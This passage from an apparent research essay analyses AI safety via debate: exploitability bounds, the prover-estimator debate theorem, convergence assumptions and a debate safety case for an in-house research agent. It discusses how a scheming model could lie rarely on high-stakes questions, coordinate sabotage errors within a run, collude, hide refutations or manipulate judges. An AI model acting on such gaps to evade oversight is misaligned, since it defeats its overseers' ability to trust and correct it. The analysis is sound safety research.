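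Success on easy questions also can't replace the missing guarantee. If a trained answerer gets 1,000 out of 1,000 test questions right, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 0.3 percent on questions drawn from the same source. This calculation needs no game theory, but it doesn't cover other questions. Test questions have known answers, so most are questions that people can already check, while debate is meant for questions they can't yet check.

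### How much dishonesty fits within a small exploitability

Even if training comes close to equilibrium, the answerer may still use the flawed argument (F). In the two-move debate, an exploitability of 0.05 allows F in about 9 percent of debates, because F's payoff against the specific refutation (S) is 0.55 lower than honesty's. In general, an exploitability of $\epsilon$ allows F in up to a fraction $\epsilon/\Delta$ of debates, where $\Delta$ is honesty's advantage over F against the critic's best reply. This advantage depends on the judge. If the judge only half follows the refutation, so that F wins 0.60 against S instead of 0.10, $\Delta$ falls to 0.05. The equilibrium is still honest, but an exploitability of 0.05 now allows the answerer to use F in every debate.

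Averaging over questions hides rare lies. An answerer that is honest on 999 questions out of 1,000 and always uses F on the remaining one lowers its average win rate by only 0.00055. Detecting a drop of that size by counting wins takes about three million debates. The payoff also doesn't depend on how important a question is. If the one question is whether a new AI system is safe to release and the rest are routine, the answerer can be within 0.001 of equilibrium and still get the only important question wrong every time.

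The number of games in the theorems typically grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so reducing the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.0005 takes 10,000 times as many games. Training on serious questions more often requires fewer games. If they make up half of the training questions, always lying on them lowers a debater's average payoff by 0.275. But the trainer has to recognise which questions are serious, and a model that wanted to cause harm could look for the ones the trainer had missed.

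### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* comes with one of the most detailed theorems linking equilibrium to correct answers. The prover plays the answerer's part and the estimator plays the critic's. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees with it.
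2. The prover claims that the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the question into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. The protocol samples one combination and works out what it implies for the question. The prover gains if this differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
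4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the sampled answer.

The protocol deals with obfuscated arguments by not requiring the estimator to find the flaw. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If a human checks one, a prover who said 90 percent was too low gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so the average gain is zero. The estimator can also assign zero probability to all ten being true, so an argument that needs all ten fails.

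The theorem has two conditions. Provability requires that one prover strategy can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up. Stability requires that the conclusion is not too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most $\rho\delta$.

For example, suppose four of six studies favour a drug, and the conclusion is that most studies do. If one of the four, chosen at random, is wrong, each has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so $\rho=4$. Similarly, a proof that needs all of its 100 steps has $\rho=100$. If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. Three of the authors found that the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects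 it.

Let $d$ be the depth of the debate, meaning the number of times the prover narrows the question to a subclaim. The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so that an estimator caught lying late loses more than it gained earlier. An honest prover can then secure an average payoff of $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on any question that meets both conditions. If $\gamma$ is the share of questions the prover gets wrong, the proof shows that

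$$\gamma\;\le\;2\epsilon+\eta\rho^{d+1}+2\alpha\rho^{d+1}\;<\;5\epsilon.$$

The first term covers questions on which provability or stability fails. The second covers the inaccuracy $\eta$ that remains even in a good estimator. The third covers the distance $\alpha$ from a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover commits first. The total stays below $5\epsilon$ because the theorem sets $\eta=\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ and requires $\alpha$ to be smaller than $\eta$.

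These tolerances are strict. With $\rho=4$, $d=3$ and a target of 95 percent correct answers, $\alpha$ must be below 1/25,600, or about 0.00004, where payoffs range from −1 to 1. Each of the two conditions may fail on at most one question in 25,600. If the payoffs of individual debates have a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring the average payoff to this precision takes about 25 million debates.

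The protocol also does not always save work. If every round has $w$ subclaims, the full argument grows as $w^d$, while the paper's bound on the estimator's work grows roughly as $\rho^{2d}$. By that bound, deep debates take less work than writing out the full argument only if $\rho^2$ is smaller than $w$. The example with six studies does not meet this condition, because $\rho^2$ is 16 and $w$ is 6.

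*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol to other alignment researchers. Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, commented that she admired the formalisation but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. The stability condition supports her caution, because the honest physics arguments she and Christiano gave often needed near-certainty about single claims, which suggests that they are unstable.

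### The step that assumes convergence

The theorem describes what happens at an equilibrium. The paper discusses convergence only afterwards, when it proposes training the debaters with standard methods that converge to an equilibrium.

Such methods exist for small games. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) prove in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that the final policies of a leader-follower algorithm converge quickly to the equilibrium of a regularised game, but the proof covers only policies stored as tables. They also develop a version for neural networks. Pfau (2025) notes in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that proofs of efficient convergence for gradient descent apply to convex losses (roughly, those shaped like a single bowl), and that today's models usually have non-convex losses. He therefore expects researchers to use theory to show that equilibria are honest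 and experiments to show that training has reached one.

A Stackelberg equilibrium also requires the estimator to have a near-best response to every strategy the prover might commit to, not just the current one. In practice, retraining the estimator has to succeed each time the prover changes. The paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, which turns training into a repeated search for best responses. As in any other debate, that search can miss rare but effective replies.

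The paper's test of success, the prover's average payoff, can detect failure but not confirm success without assuming convergence. An honest prover gets at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator, so a lower payoff shows that the prover is not playing the honest strategy or that provability or stability does not hold.

A high payoff is harder to interpret, because a weak estimator also produces one. For a prover that earns exactly the threshold, the bound on its share of wrong answers is $\rho^{d+1}(\eta+\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is now how far the estimator falls short of its best response. In the example above, $\rho^{d+1}$ is 256. If $\alpha$ is 0.004, the bound is above 100 percent, so the payoff no longer limits how often the prover is wrong.

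### The debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues show what a developer would need in addition to such a theorem. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It does one or two weeks of human work in around 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the system advises them but can't run code. In this setting, honesty means giving correct answers.

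The first two claims in the safety case are that training has reached an approximate equilibrium and that the system is mostly correct there. The third is that the error rate stays low during deployment, because the developers keep judging the agent's answers and actions by debate and keep retraining it. If one decision can do damage of at most $c$, the system makes $k$ decisions between updates and $T$ decisions in all, and its error rate at equilibrium is $\epsilon'$, the total loss is of the order

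$$c\,k\sqrt{T}+c\,\epsilon' T.$$

Ignoring constants, with $k=100$ and $\epsilon'=0.01$, the delay between updates adds an average loss of $0.10c$ per decision after a million decisions, and errors at equilibrium add $0.01c$. After 100 million decisions, each adds $0.01c$. Online training thus gradually removes the loss from adapting to new questions, but the loss from errors that the equilibrium allows remains.

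The fourth claim is that the setting is low-stakes, meaning that a few errors can't cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotaging the research would take some minimum number of bad actions, and that an agent with a low error rate won't take that many in one run. A low average error rate is not enough to support this last step, which they call straightforward. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, 0.1 percent of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. If errors are independent, only 0.35 percent of runs contain 20 or more. But an agent that coordinates its errors could make 20 in half of its runs and none in the rest, with the same average. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate errors between runs but doesn't stop it from coordinating them within a run.

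The evidence for the first claim has the largest gaps. A developer would have to show that an efficient pair of models can reach an approximate equilibrium, that training has settled, and that it has settled near that equilibrium rather than at another point where neither side improves. A proof could establish the first part, and diminishing returns from further training are evidence for the second. For the third part, Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that gradient descent won't stop at a local minimum. They also think training could be slow, because turning a model's learned hunches into deductive arguments might require very large argument trees.

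The second claim needs a standard of truth. Buhl and colleagues use an imaginary process that expands every argument and counterargument and has human judges assess every branch. Debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers with far less work. Irving divides the safety question into whether all slightly altered versions of this process are safe and whether training produces one of them. If human judges are systematically biased, some of these versions can be unsafe however well training converges. An argument could also use a word in different senses in different subclaims. A judge who sees only one subclaim would miss this, and prover-estimator debate has no safeguard against it.

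Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques", but they give reasons to expect progress. They argue that ruling out exploration hacking requires only evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, not a definition of scheming. They hope for theorems that connect improved protocols to realistic training methods, and suggest combining debate with other evidence, such as behavioural tests and studies of a model's internals.

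They also find it plausible that human judges make fewer errors when the consequences are more severe. That may be true of accidental mistakes, but a model that looks for serious questions on which judges are wrong would undo this advantage, and the safety case is supposed to hold against such a model.

### Objections from other researchers

A commenter on the version that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) posted online argued that providing a universal guarantee against exploration hacking would involve solving most of the difficulty of alignment. If a model knows a password that no amount of guessing would find, the guarantee would have to ensure that the model reveals it. Getting a model to reveal everything it knows that people could verify is almost the same as aligning it.

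This is a convincing argument against a universal guarantee. A debate needs less than that, because the critic only has to reveal knowledge that would defeat the arguments it faces. But the trainer doesn't know in advance which knowledge that is, and a capable answerer would prefer arguments that the critic knows how to refute but conceals the refutation.

The same commenter expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so there would be no plateau to show that they had become good enough. Kenton and colleagues later found that their debaters did stop improving against one another. This makes the problem worse, because debaters that plateau in this way can still be highly exploitable.

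Another commenter worried that debaters would push human judges, or models of them, toward unfamiliar cases where their judgement is unreliable. The authors replied that they were looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from the cases people usually judge correctly. They acknowledged that such a protocol may not be competitive with less cautious methods if important questions are too unfamiliar.

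A third commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would converge on conveying subtle truths and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead. The reply was that a single inconsistent or manipulative step can lose a whole recursive debate, whereas in an ordinary debate it can go unnoticed among many other claims. Later experiments partly support both sides. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained mostly bluffed when the judge was weakened, but the answers stayed accurate when the answerer could respond.

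The debaters could also collude. Buhl and colleagues answer that a debater who keeps quiet about a flaw gives up reward, so an exploration guarantee would expose collusion too. Much of the argument therefore depends on this guarantee, although nobody yet knows how to provide it. Replying to another objection, Buhl, writing as Marie_DB, agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch.

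### Claims that don't need the assumptions

Without the assumptions, a trainer can still claim that the debaters resist every opponent trained against them. For example, if none of 20 new critics gained more than 0.05 against a fixed answerer, the trainer can report that result with the critics' starting models, amount of training and rules. The claim also covers critics drawn at random from the 20, because a random mixture does no better on average than its best member.

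It doesn't cover a critic that combines their skills. Suppose an answerer hides half of its flaws in the statistics and half in the law. It wins 45 percent of debates against a critic that knows only statistics or only law, but 10 percent against a critic that reads the argument and then uses whichever skill fits. A trainer can test for this with little compute by having each critic write a reply and having a model of the judge choose the strongest.

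A trainer can also restrict the game to a pool of saved models, play every answerer against every critic, and compute an approximate equilibrium of the restricted game. Realizability and coverage then hold trivially, because every strategy is in the pool and every pairing has been played. But if no critic in the pool plays S, the answerer uses the flawed argument at that equilibrium.

Experiments can support claims about accuracy that don't involve equilibrium. For example, Kenton and colleagues can say that adding a critic raised peak accuracy on their mathematics problems, with their judge and word limit. Extending this result to questions nobody can check requires arguing that debates on those questions would go the same way.

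Even a well-supported claim about honesty is narrower than a claim about alignment. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael criticises the argument that we could solve alignment by making a model truthful and then asking it what to do. He calls this a motte and bailey, in which people defend a modest claim but rely on a bolder one. Holland and colleagues also argue that even when a verdict is correct, debaters can choose which of the arguments supporting it to present.

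Individual refutations can be valuable whether or not debate training converges to honest play. If a critic supplies an input that makes a program fail, anyone can run the program and confirm the error, even if the critic's strategy is far from equilibrium.
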